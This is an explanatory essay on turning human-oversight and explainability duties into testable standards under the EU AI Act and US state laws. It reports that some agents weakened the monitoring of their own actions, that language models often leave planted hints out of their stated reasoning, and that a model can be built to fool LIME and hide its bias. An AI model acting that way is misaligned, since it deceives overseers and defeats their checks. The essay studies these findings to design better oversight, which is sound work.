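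Drivers react faster when they have less time, but their responses can be worse. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, many of which simulated urgent situations, and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those warned at five seconds acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

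A test that measures only when the driver's hands reach the wheel would miss this. ISO's (2018) technical report on human performance in automated driving includes measures for how people regain control, but technical reports contain no requirements. A regulator could use measures like these to limit, for example, how far the car drifts in its lane in the 30 seconds after a handover. Most experiments use simulators and volunteers who expect something to happen, and drivers who have used a reliable system for a year may well respond more slowly.

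Human reaction times rule out relying on a supervisor watching a screen to stop the warehouse vehicle from hitting someone. At two metres per second, the vehicle needs three metres to stop. If the supervisor takes three seconds to react, it travels another six metres in that time, so the supervisor would have to start reacting when it is nine metres from the person. At that distance, a vehicle with a working detector would not have started braking either, so the supervisor would see nothing wrong. An automatic safeguard therefore has to prevent the collision, though the supervisor can deal with a vehicle that has already stopped.

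### How well people catch errors

An overseer with plenty of time may still accept a wrong answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were correct only 46 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 per cent when it was right.

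Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. People who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people followed its preference in up to 90 per cent of cases. A human who approves every shortlist might therefore do little to correct biased CV-screening software.

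Rare errors are especially hard to catch. In Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target object missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. This was a visual search, so the numbers may not carry over to CVs. But the result suggests that overseers could become less attentive as a system improves, and that a test with many planted errors may overestimate the share they catch in daily work.

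Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that humans working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Most of these experiments measured average performance, so the finding is weaker evidence against oversight than it may seem. A warehouse supervisor who prevents one serious accident is probably worth having, even if the supervision slows work slightly.

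Overseers can also cause harm by intervening when they should not. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, includes the risks of human intervention among those that effective oversight should reduce. A test should therefore count unnecessary interventions as well as missed errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything the software suggests would otherwise get a perfect score.

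### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what those people must be able to do: understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The paper calls this a capability standard and argues that a regulator can verify it no better than a client can.

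This argument is too pessimistic about the last two abilities. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking that an operator can take control at any time during operation, and a tester can check this as easily for a vehicle as for a press. The argument is much stronger for automation bias, because an assessor can confirm that a recruiter has an "override" button but not that the recruiter will use it when the software is wrong.

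*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can satisfy the Act's logging rules without showing that effective oversight was possible. For example, a log might record that a recruiter confirmed a rejection at 10:03. It would be more useful if it also showed what was on the screen, how long the recruiter looked at it and whether the recruiter had the authority to reverse the decision.

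The people overseeing a system need the authority to intervene, and the provider controls only part of how oversight works. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to competent and trained people. The warehouse vehicle's supplier can install a stop button, but it cannot prevent a warehouse manager from penalising staff who press it.

Article 14 does set one numerical requirement. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer misses half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, a quarter of the false matches get past both, but the second reviewer adds nothing if the same misleading similarity fools both. An assessor can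 easily count the reviewers, but it is harder to establish that their mistakes are independent.

### The draft standard on oversight

CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to support Article 14. They originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in prEN 18229-1, and AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, still described it that way in December 2025. Part 1 of the May draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment in Germany from August until 7 October 2026.

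According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the draft contains both requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector. Its full wording is not freely available, but the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the drafters have considered many of the problems found in experiments. The list has separate headings for the reaction timeframe, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The warehouse vehicle's last three metres would be one of those cases.

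The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. It also has functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state. These requirements are concrete enough for an assessor to test one by one. A standard for all sectors is less likely to set a time limit, so the provider would probably have to derive one from the risk scenarios.

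*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that a threshold for effective oversight is difficult to set because there is no ground truth for "safe enough" and because effectiveness depends on the technology, the person and the setting. A provider could test for automation bias by planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and report that reviewers caught 46 per cent of them, but someone would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

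ISO and IEC are preparing their own document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It is titled as guidance, so it is less likely than the European draft to contain requirements.

### What a number can fix

For the warehouse vehicle, a product committee could write numerical rules for at least four aspects of control:

| Aspect | Possible rule | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
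| Stop time | Standstill within 2.5 seconds of a command, at two metres per second and full load | Whether anyone gives the command in time |
| Availability of the control | A working stop command for 99.9 per cent of operating time | Whether the failures come at dangerous moments |
| Alert lead time | An alert at least ten seconds before the vehicle needs a human | Problems that the vehicle does not recognise |
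| Tested success rate | Correct responses by supervisors to 57 of 60 staged faults, with no more than three unnecessary stops in 60 normal runs | Performance at the end of a night shift |

These figures are illustrative, though the first follows from the vehicle's half-second reaction time and braking rate. Each of the four rules has a measure, a criterion and a possible test, and becomes an obligation when written into a standard with "shall".

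An average can still mislead. With 99.9 per cent availability, a vehicle that runs 20 hours a day has no working stop command for 72 seconds a day, during which it could travel 144 metres. If the failures all happen in one distant aisle with poor reception, the workers there bear most of the risk. A better rule is that the vehicle must stop whenever it loses the signal, which a tester can check by switching off the transmitter.

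### Thousands of decisions an hour

CV screening has nothing like a braking distance from which to derive a time limit. Suppose the software assesses 3,000 applications an hour and a careful review takes two minutes. Reviewing every application would take 100 people working without a break, which would defeat the purpose of the software. A single reviewer who had to confirm every result would have 1.2 seconds for each.

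The company could instead have five people review a random 5 per cent of applications, or 150 an hour. If the software wrongly rejects one applicant in 100, it makes 30 such mistakes an hour, and the sample contains 1.5 of them on average. Reviewers who caught half of those would correct only one in 40 of the software's wrongful rejections.

But in a 40-hour week the reviewers would read 6,000 applications, a sample large enough to reveal patterns, such as whether the software rejects qualified women much more often than qualified men. This retrospective review of the system may protect applicants better than a person who nominally approves every decision. To help the people already rejected, the company would also have to reopen their applications, which is possible only if the jobs are still vacant.

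### When stopping is not enough

A software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by using other programs, may have no safe state to return to. Suppose a recruitment agent starts sending 500 rejection emails to the wrong applicants, and someone stops it after 200. The agent stops within a second, as a standard might require, but 200 people have already received rejections. Stopping halfway can also make things worse. If an agent has cancelled an employee's old contract but not yet created the new one, it should probably finish.

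TS 8200 warns that some side effects are irreversible, although its examples are material processing and manufacturing. It also defines an atomic operation as one that a system is guaranteed to perform either completely or not at all. Engineers could use such operations to prevent the half-finished contract, since both changes can be made in one database. They cannot do the same for emails, which leave the company's systems as soon as the agent sends them.

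The usual alternative is to require approval beforehand. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends this for actions such as sending a message or publishing a file, because no local control can reverse them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that reacting to an agent's actions may not be effective enough under Article 14, but notes that overseeing them in advance raises the question of who is responsible for doing so.

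A standard could require approval for every payment above €100 or every message to more than ten people, and a tester could try to make the agent break the rule. Listing all the actions that need approval is difficult when an agent can use hundreds of programs. A short list will miss some harmful actions, while a long one may produce so many requests that people approve them without reading them. Developers have also reported agents that weakened the monitoring of their own actions, so a standard would need to require monitoring and stop controls that the agent cannot change.

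## What explainability requirements can specify

A recruiter who can override the CV-screening software has to decide when to do so, and a rejected applicant may want to know what to challenge. Both need an explainable system, meaning one whose reasons a given human audience can understand. A standard can require a company to give reasons and can test whether they match what the software does. But the public parts of the international documents on explainability do not set a pass mark for this test, and experiments show that an explanation can convince people without identifying what caused the decision.

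### Rationales and justifications

Suppose the CV-screening software gives 30 points to applicants who have both a degree and five years' experience, deducts 20 for a career gap of more than a year, and shortlists anyone with at least 25. An applicant with the degree, the experience and such a gap scores 10 and is rejected. The rejection email says this is because the applicant has never managed a team. The applicant has in fact never managed one, and the job advertisement asked for management experience, but the software does not use management experience in the score.

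TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification on explainability, distinguishes between two kinds of reason. A rationale identifies what affected the decision, which here includes the career gap. A justification, here the lack of management experience, is enough to support the decision, whether or not it affected the outcome. TS 6254 accepts either as the basis for an explanation, so the email counts as an explanation even though an applicant who followed it by managing a team for two years would still score 10.

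Justifications can be useful. A doctor who has to explain a computer-aided diagnosis to a patient may care more about whether the scan supports it than about how the software reached it. But someone investigating discrimination needs the rationale. Women are more likely than men to have long career gaps, and nothing in the email indicates that the gap mattered.

An investigator who can rerun the software can tell the two apart by changing one input at a time. Removing the gap raises the applicant's score from 10 to 30, which is enough to reach the shortlist, while adding management experience instead leaves it at 10.

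### What TS 6254 covers

TS 6254 begins by listing ten groups who might need an explanation, including users, developers, auditors, authorities and the people whom a decision affects. Developers can change the system, so they benefit from details of its inner workings. For someone applying for a loan, ISO/IEC suggest concentrating on what that person can understand and control, even if the explanation is then less faithful to how the system works. This is sensible advice for keeping explanations short, but a company that followed it could leave out the most important reason for a rejection if the applicant can't change it, as with a past career gap.

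The document then follows the life cycle from inception to retirement. It treats explanations as a component that developers must build and evaluate, and as a tool for improving the rest of the system. For example, the warehouse vehicle's developers might discover from an explanation that their camera model recognises people mainly by their high-visibility vests.

Next comes a taxonomy. Explanations can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering how the model generally works. They can take the form of numbers, images, text, examples or interactive tools. ISO/IEC sort the technical approaches into four families:

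- empirical analysis, such as studying errors or removing part of a model to see what changes;
- post hoc methods, which analyse a model after training;
- inherently interpretable components, whose criteria people can read directly;
- designs that make a system easier to explain, for example by having it produce a rationale as an extra output.

The March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC (2025) has an annex on limitations, whose headings include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, information overload and excessive persuasion. Persuasion is a particular concern for CV screening because recruiters often follow biased recommendations even without a persuasive explanation.

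The free samples of TS 6254 end in the clause on stakeholders, so the wording of the later clauses and the annex is not public. According to its scope, the document offers guidance, and BSI presents it that way too. TR 5469 also discusses transparency but, as a technical report, sets no requirements.

### Two properties that someone could measure

TS 6254 defines two properties that could become part of a checkable requirement. One is behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Suppose the explanation given for a piece of hiring software is the rule "reject anyone who has never managed a team". If an assessor applies that rule to 1,000 old applications and gets the software's decision in 700 of them, the explanation's behavioural accuracy is 70 per cent. The definition contains no formula or threshold.

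Simulatability is people's ability to work out a system's output in their heads from the information they receive. To test it for hiring software, an assessor could give recruiters the explanation and some new applications, then count how often they correctly predict the software's decision.

If the software rejects 90 per cent of applicants, the useless explanation "it rejects everyone" has a behavioural accuracy of 90 per cent. The assessor can avoid this by testing explanations on equal numbers of shortlisted and rejected applications, where this one would score 50 per cent.

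Correlations are harder to deal with. If nearly everyone with a career gap has also worked part-time, an explanation that attributes decisions to part-time work could match almost every decision even if the software uses the gap. The assessor would have to change the gap and the part-time work separately in the applications to find out which one the software uses.

### IEEE 7001: levels that an assessor can check

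IEEE, an engineering association that also writes standards, has published a standard with actual requirements. IEEE (2021) describes IEEE 7001 as setting "measurable, testable levels of transparency". Winfield and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft, which has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In shortened form, the levels for robots include:

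| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
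| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The assessor checks whether the system has the feature for a given level. If the warehouse vehicle hits a crouching worker, a level 3 log might show that the camera model detected no person and the software kept the vehicle moving. Two assessors should agree on whether the log contains those entries.

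These levels are not tied to risk. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a two-tonne vehicle with no recorder could comply by having a good manual. Winfield and colleagues warn that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and recommend using an ethical risk assessment to choose the levels. In their example, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators and explains that higher levels are unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Another maker could assess the same risks differently and choose level 1.

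Checking that a feature is present also does not show that its answers are true. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, so a "why" button that gave false reasons would not qualify. But an assessor who presses the button and hears a plausible reason still needs a way to check whether it is true.

### NIST's four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, separate the existence of an explanation from its truth. Their principles are:

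- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience understands them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

The rejection email satisfies the principles of explanation and meaningfulness but fails on accuracy. Under the principle of knowledge limits, the software should also decline to score a CV in a language its developers never tested.

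The principles are voluntary and contain no thresholds. Phillips and colleagues wrote that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy, and that such measures might not be universal. They also noted that accuracy can conflict with meaningfulness, since an applicant may not understand a complete account of a complex model.

People might not meet the accuracy principle either. Phillips and colleagues conclude from psychological research that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable. A recruiter who rejects a candidate because of a career gap may sincerely blame the candidate's lack of management experience. An investigator can test an explanation of the software's decision by changing one detail of the CV and running the software again, but a recruiter shown the changed CV may remember the original.

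### Why attribution methods disagree

For models too complex to read, developers often use attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the output. LIME makes small changes to an input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Even for the simple scoring rule above, reasonable methods disagree about which factor is most important. A degree adds nothing if it comes before experience in the order and 30 points if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 15. Experience also has a value of 15, and the career gap has a value of −20, which makes the gap look most important. But if an analyst removes one item at a time from the complete application, the gap looks least important, because removing it raises the score by only 20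 points, while removing either the degree or the experience lowers it by 30. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A standard that asked for "the most important factor" without naming a method would let the company choose its answer.

Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six popular attribution methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their work.

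Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed "sanity checks" for heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model. They replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Some methods produced much the same map after the model had lost what it learned. If a heat map for the warehouse vehicle still outlines a worker after this treatment, it probably shows the edges in the image rather than what the detector learned. The check is easy to turn into a requirement, but a method can pass it and still be inaccurate.

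Attribution methods also have mathematical limits. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) studied methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the change in the output and combine linearly. They proved that for sufficiently flexible models, such methods can be no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. Suppose the software adds four points for each year of experience up to ten, then deducts four for each further year. An applicant with 13 years gets 28 points for experience, so experience has a strongly positive attribution compared with having none, but one more year would lower the score. They also found that once a user has a specific question, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better than a general attribution method.

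Companies can also manipulate explanations. Phillips and colleagues describe how to build a biased model that behaves differently on the artificial inputs LIME generates. The explanation then reflects the model's behaviour on those inputs and hides its bias against real applicants.

### Whether language models report what drove their answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and CV-screening software built on one could show this text to recruiters. Researchers often test such reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly affected the result, so they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

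In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers. According to one AI grader, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with a range of 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. A second grading procedure, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three AI judges, put the overall figure at 82.6 per cent.

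Such a difference could decide whether a model passes. If a standard required 80 per cent, three of the 12 models would pass with the single grader and seven with the combined procedure, and six would pass with one but fail with the other. The wording of the hints matters too. A 2025 study that Young cites found an acknowledgment rate of 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8 per cent with more explicit hints, different grading criteria and possibly a newer version of the model. A checkable requirement would therefore have to specify the hints and the grader as well as the percentage.

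A recruiter who uses an AI model may see only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that were influenced by hints. In 55.4 per cent of them, only the reasoning text acknowledged the hint, and in another 11.8 per cent neither the reasoning nor the answer did. An auditor who reads the reasoning would catch many more of these influences than an applicant who receives a polished summary.

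Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports human-verified cases in which models used plainly illogical steps and presented them as sound. It found 13 cases among 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two among 172 for DeepSeek-R1. When shown its own reasoning in a separate session, each of these two models identified an illogical step in all of its cases.

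However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short explanation leaves something out, and the omission matters if the reader needs the missing information. In CV screening, for example, leaving out an applicant's sex would matter if it had affected the decision.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They compare accuracy with and without the explanation:

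normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means that the explanation eliminates all errors, a score of 0 means that it doesn't help, and a negative score means that it misleads. The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age, and used five AI models as observers. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

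But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although its stated principle implied that it would continue straight.

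Tools that describe a model's internal activity do not yet solve the problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three of these tools by asking an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely detected that one caused the other.

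The edits were much more informative. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the mistake in only one of 30. An auditor who can run the software can currently establish a cause better by making such edits than by asking for an explanation.

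### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as employers, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. An assessor can check whether the instructions contain these items, but the article does not define how well a deployer must be able to interpret the output.

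Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including hiring. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant would ask the employer, which may depend on the software's provider for the answer. The article does not include a way to measure whether an explanation is clear or faithful.

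The EU's Court of Justice was more specific in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that people subject to such automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" suggests that a justification unrelated to the real procedure would not be enough.

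The court also held that a company cannot comply merely by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. It suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company could tell the rejected applicant that the software would have shortlisted the same CV without the career gap. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

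The ruling makes the purpose of an explanation clearer than Article 86 does, but it sets no numerical test. A standard could supply one.

### A requirement for fidelity

A requirement based on changed data might read:

> Every explanation of a rejection shall name a change to the application that would have led the software to shortlist it. The assessor shall draw 300 rejected applications at random, make only the named change in each, and rerun the software. The software shall then shortlist at least 285 of them.

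The requirement contains all four elements. The obligation is to name a change, the measure is the share of named changes that work, the criterion is 285 successes out of 300, and the method is to edit and rerun. The result would still be somewhat uncertain, because 285 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 92 to 97 per cent. If the software's answers vary, a committee would also need to specify how many times to run each application. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses for each version of a prompt.

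The rejection email would fail this test, because adding management experience does not change the decision. But a company could pass and still hide the penalty for career gaps from every applicant. Suppose the software also gives 15 points for a master's degree. The company could truthfully tell the applicant that a master's degree would have raised the score from 10 to 25, which is enough for the shortlist.

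The standard could close this loophole by listing sensitive items, such as career gaps and signs of a person's sex, and requiring the assessor to edit those as well. If removing the career gap changed 80 of 300 decisions, the assessor would know that the gap mattered, regardless of the explanations given.

The edited applications have to be realistic. If an assessor fills a two-year gap by extending the applicant's last job, the applicant also gains two years' experience, and either change could explain the new result. Crude edits might also let a dishonest provider's software detect the test.

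### A requirement for users

An explanation can be accurate and still confuse its readers, so a standard could also test people:

> Before release, the provider shall test the explanations on 100 recruiters who have not used the software. Each recruiter shall see 20 applications with the software's decisions and predict its decision on an edited version of each. Half of the edited versions shall be ones that the software shortlists. A randomly chosen half of the recruiters shall also see the explanations. Their error rate shall be no more than half that of the other recruiters.

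The obligation is to run the test and pass it, the measure is the error rate, the criterion is a reduction of at least half, and the method is a randomised experiment. This pass mark corresponds to a normalised simulatability gain of 0.5. For example, if recruiters without explanations are right 60 per cent of the time, those with explanations must reach 80 per cent:

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

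None of the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested reached 0.5, although the observers in that study were AI models and the tasks were different. A committee could start with a lower pass mark, but it would need evidence from recruiters to defend any specific number.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test, in which human users and AI judges make predictions first without the explanations and then with them. This design needs fewer people than one with separate groups, but participants might improve in the second round simply through practice.

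The average could hide a serious failure. Suppose one application in five has a career gap, and the explanations never mention gaps. Recruiters might predict correctly for 95 per cent of the other applications but only 20 per cent of those with gaps. Overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, enough to pass in the example above. The standard should therefore require separate results for groups that the software might treat differently.

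The test would also miss unfairness that is easy to predict. If the software rejected everyone with a career gap and the explanations stated this clearly, recruiters could predict its decisions almost perfectly. Recruiters might also be less attentive at work than in a test. A good result would show that they can understand the software, but an employer would still need to check whether they use that understanding to correct it.

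### When to require a simpler model

For some uses, a better rule would require a model that people can read. The scoring rule in this example is such a model once the company publishes it. Anyone can see the 20-point penalty for a career gap, and an applicant can add up the score by hand. The model itself serves as the explanation, so there is no separate account that could be wrong.

A standard could require CV-screening software to use at most 15 items, each with a published number of points. An assessor could check this design rule by counting the items and recalculating some scores. The limit matters because even a readable model can be too long. Phillips and colleagues report one experiment in which people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the fuller version overloaded them.

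The main objection is that simple models may be less accurate, though Phillips and colleagues report that researchers disagree about this. Some see a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases there is none. Rudin recommends using opaque models for high-stakes decisions only if no interpretable model is as accurate.

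A standard could apply this advice by requiring the provider to build a simple model and a complex one, test both on the same applications, and use the simple one unless the complex one was better by a set margin. If the margin were three and the simple model correctly identified 78 of 100 suitable applicants while the complex one identified 79, the provider would have to use the simple model. Because the provider might be tempted to build a poor simple model, an assessor would need to be able to try improving it.

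This rule would not work for the warehouse vehicle's camera model, because nobody can write a short list of points for recognising a person from millions of pixels. Explaining each detection would also do little to help a worker the vehicle is about to hit. The supplier can instead use a laser scanner with a readable stopping rule and keep a detailed log for accident investigators.

CV screening is a mixed case because CVs are written in ordinary language. A language model could extract facts such as degrees and years of experience, and a published scoring rule could then use them. The extraction would remain opaque, but applicants could check the results. An applicant with seven years' experience whose score sheet listed two could point out the mistake without knowing how the language model worked.

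## How laws and codes give guidelines force

A voluntary guideline can gain legal force without any change to its text. Legislators can require companies to follow it or offer a defence to those that do. Courts can use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and buyers can write it into contracts. Colorado gave NIST's framework a role in its 2024 AI law, then repealed that law before it applied. California requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow their own safety rules, and the EU's code for general-purpose models works similarly. None of these laws and codes sets an acceptable level of risk.

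### Defences for companies that follow a framework

Colorado's 2024 act required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), an employer using CV-screening software could show such care by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with the NIST framework. LawFuel lists ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative.

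Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI* describes two further advantages. A company that met the act's specific requirements, such as those on documentation, would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the state would have had to prove a lack of reasonable care. The act also tied an affirmative defence, which the company has to prove, to recognised frameworks such as NIST's.

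These provisions would have given NIST's advice more weight without making it more precise. Suppose the software shortlisted 10 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women. The employer could show that it had identified the risk of discrimination, measured the disparity and judged it tolerable. The attorney general could reply that no reasonable employer would tolerate it, but the framework contains no limit to cite.

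Businesses called the act too burdensome, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law removes the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the affirmative defences. The text of the law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not mention NIST or ISO.

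The new law mainly creates duties to inform people and keep records. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, an employer must describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant may then ask for corrections to inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human review. The employer must keep records for three years.

An assessor can check most of this, but the reviewer also must not "default to the system output", which is hard to verify because people readily follow a machine's advice. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind a score. The law doesn't explicitly give the applicant the same information, so someone who lost 20 points for a career gap might never find out.

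It is uncertain when enforcement will begin. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general is still writing the detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that a federal court barred enforcement of the old act or its replacement for violations that occur up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

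Texas offers a defence based on the NIST framework. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk-management framework.

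NIST's profile suggests about 200 actions and makes none of them compulsory. Whether a company that had taken 150 of them would "substantially comply" could depend on which ones it had left out. The Texas defence usefully rewards companies for looking for their own violations, but it doesn't specify how safe or fair their systems must be.

### Reasonable care in court

A guideline can also matter in court even when no statute mentions it. Under negligence law, a company is liable if it fails to take reasonable care and this failure injures someone. Suppose one of Firm A's warehouse vehicles breaks the leg of a visiting lorry driver, who sues. Firm A could produce its risk register as evidence of care. The driver's lawyer could point out that ISO/IEC 23894 recommends monitoring, but that Firm A recorded only injuries and ignored the daily near misses.

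An auditor cannot fail a company for ignoring a "should" in a guideline, but a jury can count it against the company. The risk register could also count against Firm A if it shows that managers knew the camera missed crouching people and decided against a second sensor.

American courts have long accepted industry practice as evidence without letting it settle the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court still held the owner liable. The judge, Learned Hand, later proposed a formula for such cases, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

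*B* < *PL*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. A second sensor would cut contacts in Firm A's fleet from 7.3 a year to 0.73. If the average contact causes $5,000 of harm, the sensors would prevent about $33,000 of harm a year. They would cost $20,000 a year, or $200 for each of the 100 vehicles. Firm A was therefore negligent by this test, even though it had followed the guideline and met its own criterion.

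The court would in effect supply the acceptance criterion that the guideline leaves out, but only after someone had been hurt, and another jury might put a different value on a broken leg. Juries also seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, so a supplier reading the verdict might not learn which miss rate would have been low enough.

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a system for designating expert AI auditors, called independent verification organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. Failing to comply with such a standard does not create liability by itself, and no company has to commission an audit.

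Earlier versions of the bill went further. According to BillTrack50, the original would have given developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. An injured person would have had to rebut that presumption as well as prove the rest of the case. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards, with the advanced standards covering whether a system's level of risk was appropriate for its purpose.

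The final law omits both the presumption and the two sets of standards. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating the auditors, and applicants propose their own metrics and methods. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because without an agreed level of safety, a developer could have gained legal protection by choosing a lenient auditor.

### What a contract can add

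A warehouse owner who writes ISO/IEC 23894 into a contract to buy a vehicle should add terms that a court can enforce, such as a maximum rate at which the vehicle may fail to detect crouching people, the right to test for it, and a refund if the vehicle fails. The guideline can help the buyer and seller decide which terms to include.

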